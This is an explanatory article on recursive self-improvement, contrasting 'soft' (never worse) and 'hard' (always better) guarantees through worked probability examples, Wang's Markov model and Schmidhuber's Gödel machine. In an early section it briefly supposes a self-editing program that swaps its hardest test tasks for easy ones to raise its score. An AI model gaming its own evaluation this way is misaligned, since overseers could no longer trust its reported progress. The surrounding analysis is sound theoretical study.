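# Soft and hard recursive self-improvement: what each guarantees

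## What soft and hard recursive self-improvement mean

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself, and some of those changes make it better at changing itself further. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion".

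"Soft" and "hard" describe two possible guarantees for recursive self-improvement. Each new version of a soft self-improver is at least as good as the last (≥), but it isn't guaranteed to get better by any particular date. A hard self-improver gets better with every modification (>). People arguing about the future of AI can easily assume the hard guarantee when a design supports only the soft one. These terms are not standard, and other writers use them to mean different things.

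### The loop and its parts

Suppose a program that can edit its own source code solves 60 of a fixed set of 100 puzzles. It writes an edited copy of itself, and a script runs the copy on the same 100 puzzles. If the copy scores well enough, it replaces the original and writes the next edit.

The current version is the program between two changes. The proposer generates candidate changes, and here it is the part of the code that writes edits. The measure, V, is the quantity used to judge whether one version is better than another, here the number of tasks solved. The gate is the rule for adopting or rejecting a proposed change, here a comparison of two scores. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the same cycle: the system proposes a change, evaluates it, and keeps it if it succeeds, and the modified system takes part in the next round.

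Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, reduces recursive self-improvement to a short loop. A program from a finite set generates another program from the set. If the new program scores better, it replaces the old one, and the process repeats. Wang's example has four programs, ranked from p1 (best) to p4 (worst). The run starts with p3, which generates p4, and the loop discards p4 because it scores worse. Then p3 generates p2, which replaces it, and p2 generates p1, which replaces p2. No program in the set beats p1, so it is never replaced.

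People disagree about whether the gate has to belong to the system. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a mailing-list message, Mahoney (2008) asked for a working model of recursive self-improvement and ruled out genetic algorithms because the agents do not choose the fitness function that selects among random changes. The puzzle program does not meet that standard, since somebody else picked the 100 tasks. Most current research would not meet it either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that nearly all study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed evaluator outside itself. It contrasts this with open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed outside anchor.

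The soft and hard guarantees both nearly require a fixed evaluator, because they compare V for the next version with V for the current one. That comparison means little if the program has rewritten the test in between. For example, a program that replaces its ten hardest tasks with ten easy ones can raise its score from 60 to 70 without solving anything it couldn't solve before.

### Better at tasks, or better at improving

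The score in the example measures how well the program solves puzzles, not how well it writes edits, and an edit can improve one ability without the other. One edit might add a table of common puzzle tricks, which raises the score from 60 to 63 but leaves the edit-writing code unchanged. Another might double the rate at which the program finds useful edits but leave the score at 60. The process is recursive only if the program gets better at writing edits, whether on its own or as a by-product of getting better at puzzles.

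*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) bases the distinction on whether the system acts better and whether the new procedure teaches better. It also describes a control that can separate these two effects, in which researchers compare the full system with one that keeps its original improver while everything else in it improves. If the full system outperforms the other, revising the improver helped.

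*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a stricter test. A successor counts as better at improving if it can make a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its producer needed, or a greater one with the same resources. Suppose the puzzle program needed 50 attempts to get from 60 to 63. Its successor starts at 63, so the relevant comparison is the number of attempts it needs to get from 63 to 66. Even that comparison slightly understates the successor's ability if the easy puzzles have already been solved.

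Researchers have built loops meant to improve the improver itself. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a program to improve other programs, then ran it on itself. The program queried a language model several times for candidate solutions and returned the one that did best on a given utility function.

One could also score programs by their ability to improve. Wang does this in his model, where a program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program in the set, so a lower score is better. In the four-program example, the scores are 0 for p1, 4/3 for p2, 8/3 for p3 and about 3.06 for p4. A program may rank well because it tends to generate good successors, whatever its other uses. Wang notes that computing these scores for his simulations took longer than checking every program to find the best one. Practical loops therefore tend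 to score task performance, and their designers have to assume that the ability to improve rises with it.

### The soft guarantee

Soft self-improvement requires that V(next) ≥ V(current) at every step. This allows V to stay the same forever, so a writer who relies on the inequality may or may not mean that V ever rises.

On the weaker reading, V may never increase. A puzzle program stuck at 60 after a million edits satisfies it, and so does one whose gate rejects every edit. J. S. Hall describes a less trivial case. Suppose human intelligence is enough, given time, to create an AI equal to a human. That AI could then create another at the same level, but it does not follow that either the human or the AI can improve itself without limit. A chain of equally capable AIs still counts as a soft self-improver on this reading.

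V can stay flat even when a better version is within reach. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, lists the procrastination paradox, in which a system may put off a change forever because making it now is no more desirable than making it later. He also raises, as an optional property of self-improving systems, a guarantee "not to decrease in intelligence, even temporarily", which is soft self-improvement, though he doesn't use that term. He doubts that this guarantee is always attainable, because the design landscape may contain local maxima. These are designs that every small change makes worse, so reaching a better design means passing through worse ones. A system at a local maximum can still keep the guarantee by staying where it is, but it then gives up the prospect of improving.

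On the stronger reading, every version must have some later version with a strictly higher V, with no limit on how much later it comes. Yampolskiy reports a formal definition by Mahoney that contains the same pair of conditions, although Mahoney applied them to the output of a single program as it runs. Mahoney says a program has a goal at a given time if its output never scores lower on that goal at any later time and scores higher at some later time. He then defines an "improving sequence" as an infinite series of programs in which each improves on the one before, which is close to the hard guarantee.

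*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) gives a probabilistic analogue of the stronger reading. It studies a gate meant to admit beneficial changes and block dangerous ones. One condition requires the gate's acceptance rates for good changes to sum to infinity over all steps, so that the system accepts infinitely many improvements. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition because their sum grows without limit, even though the rates shrink towards zero. Improvements would then keep arriving, but at longer and longer intervals and with no deadline for any of them. The condition on dangerous changes secures only a positive probability of never accepting one, which is weaker than the "never" in the soft guarantee.

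No finite run can refute the stronger reading. If the puzzle program has stayed at 60 for a million edits, its designer can still maintain that it will improve later. Support for the claim has to come from an argument about the design, such as a proof that the proposer will eventually generate every possible edit and that the gate will accept a good one.

### The hard guarantee, and what it leaves out

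Hard self-improvement requires that V(next) > V(current) for every modification. Any system that meets this also meets the soft inequality, so calling a system "soft" is informative only when it means that nobody can justify a stronger claim about it. The hard guarantee allows arbitrarily small gains. Requiring a fixed minimum gain per modification is a much stronger assumption.

The definition is incomplete because "every modification" could mean every change the system proposes or only the changes it adopts. Here are six attempts by the puzzle program under two gates. One gate adopts a candidate that ties with the current version, and the other discards it. For simplicity, the candidates have the same scores under both gates.

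| Attempt | Current score | Candidate's score | Gate that keeps ties | Gate that discards ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57 | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | adopts | rejects |
| 3 | 60 | 63 | adopts | adopts |
| 4 | 63 | 63 | adopts | rejects |
| 5 | 63 | 61 | rejects | rejects |
| 6 | 63 | 64 | adopts | adopts |

Under both gates, the score rises from 60 to 63 to 64 at the same attempts. If only adopted changes count, the gate that discards ties yields a hard self-improver, because both of the changes it adopted raised the score. The gate that keeps ties yields a soft one, because two of its four adopted changes gained nothing. A designer can thus turn a soft system into a hard one by replacing one ≥ with > in the code, but this does not make the program improve any sooner. Wang's rule, which replaces a program only when the new one is better, is already hard in this sense.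 A gate that never adopts anything is also hard, because it adopts no changes that fail to be advances.

If hard self-improvement requires every proposed change to be an improvement, not just every accepted one, neither gate comes close to meeting the definition. Four of the six proposals were no better than the version they would have replaced. To be hard in this sense, a system would need a proposer that produces only improvements, which would make the gate unnecessary.

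Discarding ties may also remove candidates that are better in ways the table does not show. The candidate in attempt 2 solved as many tasks as its parent, so a gate that uses only the task score would discard it, even though it might have been better at writing edits.

The definition also leaves open whether V is the true value or the measured one. The program's true value might be the share it solves of all the puzzles it will meet in use, and its score on the 100 tasks is an estimate of that share. If the tasks are a random sample, a score near 60 has a standard error of about five tasks, so a candidate that scores 63 may well be no better than its parent, and could be worse. It might also have picked up the answers to the test, in which case a larger rise would be equally weak evidence of improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses separate notation for true and measured value,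 and counts a new agent as a strict improvement if its true value exceeds the old agent's, whether or not the gate accepts it. Its main theorem shows that for sufficiently expressive agents, no computable gate can accept all strict improvements and nothing else.

These choices greatly change the strength of the claim. If hard self-improvement covers only adopted changes and measured scores, a programmer can build it in within a minute. If it covers adopted changes and true value, a designer would need a proof, or something close to one, to support the guarantee. If it covers proposed changes and true value, every change the system proposes must be a real improvement. The soft guarantee also depends on whether V is the measured or the true value. Rejecting every candidate with a lower test score ensures that the measured value never falls, but the true value can still fall while the scores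 hold steady.

V also has to be a single quantity. Yampolskiy objects that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area comes with a loss in another, and asks how one would rank a program that is better at chess against one that is better at poker. Similarly, a candidate puzzle program that solves 63 tasks when its parent solved 60 may have gained eight tasks and lost five. Its total is higher, but it is worse for a user who depended on one of the lost five. Both guarantees therefore hold only for the chosen V.

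### Terms that are easy to confuse with these

Readers are most likely to confuse soft and hard self-improvement with soft and hard takeoff. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and a "hard" takeoff is a fast one. Yampolskiy uses the words this way when he asks whether the process will take seconds or years, as does the entry on recursive self-improvement on the online forum LessWrong. Neither kind of self-improvement guarantees a particular speed. A hard self-improver that gains a millionth of a task per modification, once a year, would take off very slowly if at all, whereas a soft one might make no progress for a decade and then improve suddenly.

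Yampolskiy sorts self-improving software into three levels by what changes. Self-modification alters code without improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Weak self-improvement tunes performance within a largely fixed algorithm. His standard example is genetic algorithms, and he expects diminishing returns to set in quickly. Strong self-improvement requires that the system "gets better at getting better", and it could replace the original algorithm several times over. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rename the upper two levels "Weak RSI" and "Strong RSI". They hold that a system crosses from weak to strong when its improvement mechanism itself has improved, and judge that no deployed system has convincingly done so.

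Weak and strong therefore describe the improver, while soft and hard describe the sequence of values. Suppose a puzzle program writes edits with a fixed routine, and every edit it adopts increases the number of tasks it solves. It would be hard and weak. Its improver never improves, so the process is not recursive in the full sense. A program that keeps rewriting its edit-writing routine, but sometimes goes a thousand versions without a higher score, would be strong and soft.

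Some people online also contrast "easy" with "hard" recursive self-improvement. In the easy kind, AI systems replace the human researchers at a laboratory and train a better successor. In the hard kind, a system redesigns itself, perhaps including its architecture, while keeping its memories and goals. "Hard" here describes a way of building the next version that its proponents expect to be difficult, and it doesn't guarantee anything about V. A self-redesign could go badly, and a laboratory could train a series of successors from scratch, each better than the last.

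*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses a different scheme, which separates changes that last for one episode, changes that carry over into later interactions, and changes to the procedures that produce later updates. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collected the terms that writers used from Good's 1965 essay to June 2026 and found that most were used only by the writer who coined them. A few, such as "intelligence explosion" and "singularity", came into common use.

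"Recursive self-improvement" is a shared term, but it has no fixed meaning. In Cunningham's extracts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it in 2014 for an early AI that designs an improved version of itself, which then does the same, and so on. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it in 2026 for a system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy. In the same month, Clark allows both a similar "maximalist" sense and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of the AI laboratories. Cunningham has no entry for soft and hard self-improvement. His nearest pair is slow and fast takeoff, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished in 2018 by whether world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

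Technical papers usually call the two guarantees "monotonic improvement", where a value moves only one way, and "strict improvement", where the value has to rise. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025), for instance, claims monotonic improvement for a method that makes a model's outputs more consistent across rewordings of the same task. The improvement is a fall in expected Bregman divergence, which measures how far one prediction is from another. The word "monotonic" alone does not settle whether a step may gain nothing, so a reader has to check the inequality in the theorem.

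## What each definition guarantees, worked through with numbers

Neither inequality includes time or specifies the size of a gain, so calculating when a self-improver will reach a given level requires further assumptions about how often it succeeds and how much each success improves it. We assume for now that the gate compares versions without error.

### Waiting for the next improvement

Suppose each edit the puzzle program writes has the same chance p of beating the current version, whatever happened before. One edit fails with probability 1 − p, so T edits all fail with probability (1 − p)^T. If one edit in a thousand succeeds on average, 1,000 edits all fail with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The first success takes 1/p edits on average, which is 1,000 here, but a 95% chance of improving takes about 3,000 edits, and no finite number raises the chance to 100%.

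With a constant p, past failures don't shorten the average wait for a success. If p is 1 in 1,000, the average remaining wait after 1,000 failed edits is still 1,000 edits. For someone who doesn't know p, 1,000 failures in a row are also weak evidence that the program is stuck, because a program that succeeds on average three times in 1,000 edits would still fail 1,000 times in a row about 5% of the time.

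A finite average wait can still be too long to matter in practice. Suppose an improvement requires 100 particular bits of code to be right at once, and the program guesses all of them at random. Then p is 2^(−100), and the average wait is about 1.3 × 10^30 attempts, or 40 trillion years at a billion attempts per second. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) proves that, for a broad class of random search methods, the expected time to find the best string of n bits is finite, but the bound grows exponentially with n.

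Those are upper bounds, and a search can finish much sooner if V rewards partial progress. If V rises with every correct bit, a program that flips one random bit at a time and keeps only the flips that raise V needs about 520 attempts on average, even if all 100 bits start out wrong.

### When improvements get harder to find

The soft definition doesn't guarantee a constant chance of success, p. That chance may fall as the program uses up the easy edits, and the outcome then depends on how quickly it falls.

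Suppose attempt number t succeeds with probability 2^(−t), so the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every attempt has a positive chance of success, but the probability that the program never improves on its starting score is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × ..., or about 29%. A program that has failed ten times has only about a 0.1% chance of ever improving.

If the chances fall more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of failing T times in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... = 1/(T + 1). This shrinks to zero, so an improvement is certain eventually, but the average wait is infinite. Half of these programs improve on the first attempt, but one in a thousand has still not improved after 999 attempts, and one in a million after 999,999. These rare waits are long enough to make the average infinite. For independent attempts that each have some chance of failing, an improvement is certain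 only if the chances of success add up to infinity. The chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, which is why permanent failure is possible in that case.

The slower sequence describes a program that writes every candidate from scratch and learns nothing from earlier ones. If the candidates are independent draws from one distribution and never tie, each of the first n is equally likely to be the best, so the nth sets a new record with probability 1/n. *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) describes the best value so far as a random staircase that stays level for a random time and then jumps.

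*Approximately Optimal Spatial Design* (2020) puts the expected number of records in 1,000 observations at about 7, counting the first observation as a record. Sabhapandit's formula, ln N + 0.577, gives about 14 for a million observations, so the last 999,000 bring about as many records as the first 1,000. *On the Role of Global Warming on the Statistics of Record-Breaking Temperatures* derives an infinite average wait until the first record is broken in a series of independent temperatures, and *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) reports that the mean time to later records is also infinite.

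The distribution of candidates affects the size of the jumps but not the number of records. If good candidates become exponentially rarer as V rises, the typical best value grows like ln N, from about 7 after 1,000 draws to about 14 after a million. If the chance of exceeding a value x falls only as 1/x, the typical best value grows in proportion to N, from about 1,000 to about 1,000,000. In both cases the program sets about seven new records between 1,000 draws and a million.

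The soft inequality sets no maximum on a gain, so a system that has not improved for 10,000 attempts could still double its score on the next one. Blind draws are only a baseline, since a program that edits its current version may find improvements more often, or less often if it has reached a local maximum.

### Strict gains can add up to very little

Because a hard self-improver's gains can be arbitrarily small, V may never reach a given level. Suppose V starts at 0 and successive modifications raise V by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After n modifications V is 1 − 1/2^n, which is about 0.999 after ten modifications and never reaches 1.

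Shrinking gains do not always imply a ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes every level. The total passes 10 after 12,367 modifications and 20 after about 272 million.

The choice of scale also matters here. Suppose V is the share of tasks a system solves, and it rises from 0 to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Each version fails half as often as the one before. If we measured progress by how many times the failure rate has halved, the same system would gain exactly 1 with every modification, without limit. After twenty modifications, its failure rate would be below one in a million.

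Both scales rank the versions in the same order, so the system meets the hard definition on both, but it has a minimum gain on only one. Anyone who assumes a minimum gain therefore has to specify the scale and explain why equal steps on it matter for the conclusion.

### A minimum gain and a deadline

If every modification adds at least d to V, then after n modifications V is at least V0 + nd, where V0 is its starting value. The system therefore reaches a level L within (L − V0)/d modifications, rounded up. For example, a system that starts at 100 and gains at least 5 with each modification reaches 200 within 20 modifications.

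The puzzle program's score is a whole number of puzzles, so the smallest possible increase is one. Starting from 60, a hard version reaches 100 within 40 modifications, as long as it keeps finding modifications to adopt. After that it can't adopt another, because 100 is the maximum score.

The number of modifications doesn't determine how long they will take in total. If no modification takes more than three days, 20 of them take at most 60 days. If the first takes one day and each takes twice as long as the one before, 20 take about 2,900 years.

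The time per modification must also include failed attempts. Suppose a hard self-improver tries one candidate a minute, adopts one in a thousand, and gains 5 points each time it adopts one. Going from 100 to 200 takes 20,000 attempts on average, or about two weeks. The system has a 95% chance of finishing within about 28,000 attempts, or 19 days. That is 1.4 times the average, compared with three times for a single improvement, because long and short waits partly cancel out. There is still no day by which the system must have finished, so if "hard" covers only adopted changes, a hard self-improver can have the same waiting problem as a soft one.

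Designers may know only the average gain per attempt. Kötzing and Krejca (2018), in *First-Hitting Times Under Additive Drift*, prove a general form of a theorem for this case. If a process advances by an average of at least δ per step, whatever its history, the expected number of steps to a target is at most the distance divided by δ. In the example above, the average gain is 0.005 points per attempt and the target is 100 points away, which again gives a bound of 20,000 expected attempts.

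The theorem requires that the process cannot overshoot the target, and Kötzing and Krejca give a counterexample for when it can. Translated into scores, their example is a system one point short of its target. Each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of raising the score by 1,000 points and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average gain is one point per attempt, so dividing distance by gain suggests that the system reaches the target after one attempt, but it takes 1,000 on average. Counting only the progress up to the target gives an average gain of a thousandth of a point per attempt, and therefore the correct answer. Forecasts that divide a distance by an average rate of improvement can be wrong for the same reason if the average comes mostly from rare, large jumps.

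### Why a ceiling rules out a permanent minimum gain

If V can never exceed some limit B, the total future gain cannot exceed B − V0. A system that solves 60% of its tasks can gain a full percentage point at most 40 times, or a tenth of a point at most 400 times. However small the minimum gain is, only finitely many modifications can achieve it.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove this for AI agents that repeatedly revise code. Under a fixed ceiling, positive gains must shrink towards zero, because gains that always stayed above some fixed positive amount would eventually exceed any ceiling. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, proves a similar result for the share of tasks that a series of expanding systems can solve. The proof assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed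 and that each system can still solve everything its predecessors solved. The last step of the proof requires only a value that never falls and cannot exceed 1, so that step also applies to soft self-improvement.

Neither result predicts when the slowdown begins. A system could stay at 60% for a million versions and then jump to 95%, and its gains would still tend to zero.

It is often unclear whether there is a ceiling and where it lies. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues connect it to the set of changes an agent can reach. They consider a coding agent with a frozen model and a changeable scaffold (the tools, tests and prompts around the model). They assume that the model sets an ultimate ceiling, and that rewriting the scaffold can bring new changes within reach before the agent hits that ceiling. They propose an experiment to test this but did not run it. Their proof also assumes there is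 a ceiling, which a fixed set of changes doesn't always imply. For example, an agent whose only edit was "add one more" could raise an uncapped V forever.

Gains that level off in practice are weak evidence of a ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave an agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues, and the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. But each extra round also had fewer and harder issues left to solve. In a separate set of 401 development sessions, the amount of modified code fell from one commit to the next, but sessions from before AI tools showed the same pattern.

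A ceiling may also come from the test instead of the system. The puzzle program's score stops at 100 even if its ability keeps growing. But an uncapped measure doesn't guarantee unlimited ability. Chen and colleagues cite a formal result that, under its modelling assumptions, no finite amount of internal self-modification takes a system beyond its current level of computational power. They conclude that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims.

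### Wang's model and its finite expected time

Wang (2018) uses a model to show what is required for the expected time to be finite. He treats the loop described earlier as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, so each program has fixed probabilities of generating each program in the finite set.

In his four-program example, p2 generates the best program, p1, with probability 3/4 and otherwise generates p3, which the loop rejects. The expected number of steps from p2 to p1 is therefore 1/(3/4) = 4/3. Program p3 generates all four programs with equal probability, so from p3 the loop moves to p1 a quarter of the time, moves to p2 a quarter of the time, and otherwise stays at p3. If E is the expected number of steps from p3 to p1, then E = 1 + (1/4)(4/3) + (1/2)E, which gives E = 8/3.

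More generally, suppose every program except the best has a probability of at least q of generating a better one. Each improvement then takes at most 1/q steps on average. A set of n programs allows at most n − 1 improvements, so the expected total is at most (n − 1)/q steps. In the example, q is 1/2 and the bound is six steps, while the actual expected number from the worst program, p4, is about three. The bound requires a finite set of programs, probabilities that don't decline over time, and a chance of improvement from every program except the best.

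A path to better programs is the hardest of these to guarantee, and whether one exists depends on how programs are scored. Suppose the example is changed so that p3 can generate only itself or p4, and the gate ranks programs by the number of tasks they solve, with p1 best and p4 worst. A program at p3 then stays there forever, because the gate rejects p4.

Wang avoids this by scoring each program by its expected number of steps to the best one. On this score, p4 outranks the altered p3, since p4 can generate p2, and the expected time from p3 is about five steps. In this example, the loop escapes the trap by accepting a program that solves fewer tasks. The loop is a hard self-improver on Wang's score, but it breaks even the soft guarantee on task performance.

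Wang then simulated sets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about a million programs, represented as abstract probability distributions rather than working code, with ten repeats for each size. The starting program picked uniformly from the whole set, and every other program picked from a random subset of 10 to 100 programs. The expected number of steps to the best program grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the set's size (R² = 0.983), so doubling the number of programs added a roughly constant number of steps. All 100 further runs on one set of about a million programs reached the best program.

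The simulation shows that the loop can reach the best of a million programs in far fewer steps than blind guessing would take, if it already has the right score. It doesn't show that the loop does less work overall once computing that score is included. The random connections probably helped, because short routes to the best program are likely to exist when each program leads to dozens of others chosen at random. If each program could generate only the next best one, a set of a million would take up to a million steps. Wang fits the logarithmic pattern to simulated data but does not prove it.

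Real loops use scores that take less computation, and these may be poor at ranking programs by their ability to improve other programs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) examined two earlier systems in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It compared the score each system used to judge an agent with the best performance later found among that agent's descendants. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 on two sets of coding tasks. Task scores gave some information about an agent's potential to improve, but much less than Wang's 2018 model requires.

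### The guarantees compared

In this table, V0 is the starting value, L is the target level and d is the minimum gain. The rows for hard self-improvement assume that the system keeps adopting modifications, and the rows with a minimum gain assume that V has no ceiling below L.

| Assumption | No regression | Strict gain | Any level reached | Reached by a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V never falls | Yes | No | No | No |
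| V never falls and always rises again later | Yes | Eventually | No, gains may shrink | No |
| V never falls, and each attempt has at least a fixed chance of gaining d or more | Yes | With probability 1 | With probability 1 | No, only a probability for each date |
| Every modification raises V | Yes | Every time | No, gains may shrink | No |
| Every modification raises V, which has a ceiling | Yes | Every time, but gains shrink to zero | No, and none above the ceiling | No |
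| Every modification adds at least d | Yes | Every time | Yes, within (L − V0)/d modifications, rounded up | No |
| Every modification adds at least d and takes at most a fixed time | Yes | Every time | Yes, within the same number | Yes, that number times the longest time per modification |
| Wang's model, with his score | On his score only | At every replacement | The best program in the set, with probability 1 | No, only a finite expected number of steps |

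## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only on proof

A gate that compares test scores can accept a worse program because of a lucky run or a leaked answer. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the design in *Gödel Machines* and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It is the clearest attempt at a hard guarantee that covers true value and not just test scores.

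### The parts of the machine

The machine starts with two programs running in parallel. The problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, interacts with the world. The proof searcher looks for ways to rewrite the software, including the problem solver and the proof searcher itself. The machine's utility, u, is its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime, so u corresponds to V. Schmidhuber allows other utility functions, such as worst-case reward, as long as the designer can state them formally.

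The proof searcher derives theorems from axioms that the designer writes into the initial software. Some axioms describe how the hardware changes the machine's memory at each step of computation. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the pointer to the next instruction moves forward by one unless the program calls for a jump. Other axioms give the initial contents of memory, including the machine's own code. The code can include this description of itself without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

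Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond to the machine's actions. They can allow any computable probability distribution or describe a fully predictable world. Further axioms define which inputs count as reward, what resources each computation uses, and how rewards and resource use determine u. The machine also needs the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability.

To find proofs, the searcher runs many small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each one builds a proof line by line, using instructions that add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, delete a line, or record an observed part of memory as a fact. None of these instructions can insert an invalid step, so checking the finished proof is trivial. Each proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite to go with its proof.

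The searcher succeeds when a proof ends in a "target theorem", which has this form for some time t1:

u(switch to the candidate at t1) > u(keep running the current software at t1)

t1 is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If t1 has not passed, the machine changes a single bit, the switch, from 0 to 1. It then waits for t1 to pass and hands control to the candidate, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The software has no other way to set the switch or run the candidate.

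The proof only needs to establish which side is larger, without calculating either. For example, a rewrite might double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. Schmidhuber argues that if the machine will run for a long time and the rewrite takes a moment, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worth making, whatever the exact utilities are.

### Why waiting for a better rewrite already counts

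Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem covers every rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem. If the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later.

The proof starts from the machine's two options at t1, which are to switch or to leave the switch at 0. If it leaves the switch at 0, the current software keeps searching and will make any later rewrite that it proves worthwhile. The right-hand side of the target theorem is the expected utility of that whole future, so it already accounts for later rewrites and the utility lost while waiting for them. If a better rewrite were likely to turn up soon, the right-hand side would be larger and the target theorem would be false.

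Suppose a program has 100 days left to solve puzzles, and its utility is the number it solves in that time. It now solves 60 a day. If it keeps its current software, its searcher will take ten days to find a rewrite that raises the rate to 90 a day. The table compares this with three rewrites the program could make today. In this example, switching takes no time and the searcher can prove every true comparison. The "greedy" gate compares only today's rates and adopts any increase.

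| Option today | Puzzles a day, days 1–10 | Puzzles a day, days 11–100 | Total | Greedy gate | Target theorem with > | Target theorem with ≥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current software | 60 | 90 | 8,700 | | | |
| Faster solver, searcher deleted | 66 | 66 | 6,600 | adopts | rejects | rejects |
| Faster solver, searcher kept | 66 | 90 | 8,760 | adopts | adopts | adopts |
| Variables renamed, searcher kept | 60 | 90 | 8,700 | rejects | rejects | adopts |

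The greedy gate adopts a rewrite that deletes the searcher because the program then solves six more puzzles today, even though it solves 2,100 fewer over its life. A Gödel machine would reject that rewrite, since the later improvement to 90 puzzles a day counts in favour of keeping the current software.

A rewrite might change how the machine improves itself, or how it improves its way of improving. Either way, the proof has to account for all the later rewrites that the change makes possible. Schmidhuber argues that one proof therefore covers every level of self-improvement.

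"Globally optimal" is nevertheless a narrow claim. The theorem compares a rewrite with what the current searcher would otherwise find, not with every possible program. A program that solves 200 puzzles a day has no effect on the comparison if the searcher would not find it within the 100 days. The theorem also adds little to the target theorem, which already states that switching beats continuing. The proof of global optimality mainly spells out what "continuing" includes.

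The guarantee requires the axioms to be sound, meaning that everything provable from them is true. Consistency is not enough, because axioms can be free of contradiction and still include a false claim about the environment. The machine might then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### How one symbol changes the guarantee

With the strict target theorem, every rewrite the machine adopts has a higher expected utility than the version it replaces. If only adopted changes count, the machine is therefore a hard self-improver, though its gains have no guaranteed minimum size.

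The comparison is between two futures that start at the same moment, so it does not imply that u rises over time. In the example, a program that solves 90 puzzles a day can expect to solve only 900 more when it has ten days left, however well it has rewritten itself.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, which replaces > with ≥. The machine then changes itself as soon as it proves that the change won't make things worse. The optimality theorem becomes weaker too, and guarantees only that making the rewrite now is at least as good as waiting.

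This one symbol turns a hard self-improver into a soft one. In the table's last row, renaming variables gains nothing but passes the relaxed test. A machine using that test could keep making such rewrites for as long as it runs, provided that rewriting did not reduce its reward.

Discarding ties does less harm in a Gödel machine than it did with the fixed test of 100 puzzles, because the machine's utility includes the effects of later rewrites. A candidate that was better only at writing edits would score higher if that skill were going to lead to useful rewrites.

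Schmidhuber mentions the relaxed version in an example about an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to work out the best route, let alone plan tomorrow, but it may be able to prove that it should leave for the supermarket now and settle the rest later. He expects limited rewrites like this to be easier to justify than complete redesigns.

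### The limits of the proof

Both versions of the guarantee depend on the stated utility function, which need not reward intelligence. Schmidhuber points out that in some environments a machine maximises its reward by becoming "dumb". If all the reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may increase u by deleting most of its software, including the proof searcher, which ends its self-improvement.

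The machine can replace its utility function, but only if it proves that doing so is better according to the old one. This rule affects whether successors keep their original goals, which is a separate safety question.

Real hardware also makes errors, so a proof about an ideal computer may not hold for a physical one. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine would have to prove statements that are true with a given probability. The theorem could still contain the same strict inequality, but neither the theorem nor the resulting improvement would be certain.

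There is no guarantee of when the Gödel machine will find its first proof. The initial searcher works in rounds, each with about twice the time budget of the one before. In each round, it gives every proof technique a share of the budget equal to the technique's assigned probability, which is lower for longer techniques. If a technique with probability P needs f steps to write its proof, the searcher finds the proof within a small multiple of f/P steps. Schmidhuber calls this an optimal order of complexity because the factor 1/P does not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

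That factor can still be enormous. Suppose the language has ten instructions, all equally likely, and the shortest successful technique uses 20 of them. Then P is 10^(−20). If the technique takes only 1,000 steps to run, the bound on the search is at least 10^23 steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. The machine may speed up its searcher, but it must use the slow searcher to prove that the first speedup is worthwhile.

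Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that a computer can list, if strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful rewrites may therefore have no proof, and a Gödel machine ignores them. Schmidhuber accepts that for some environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove a target theorem.

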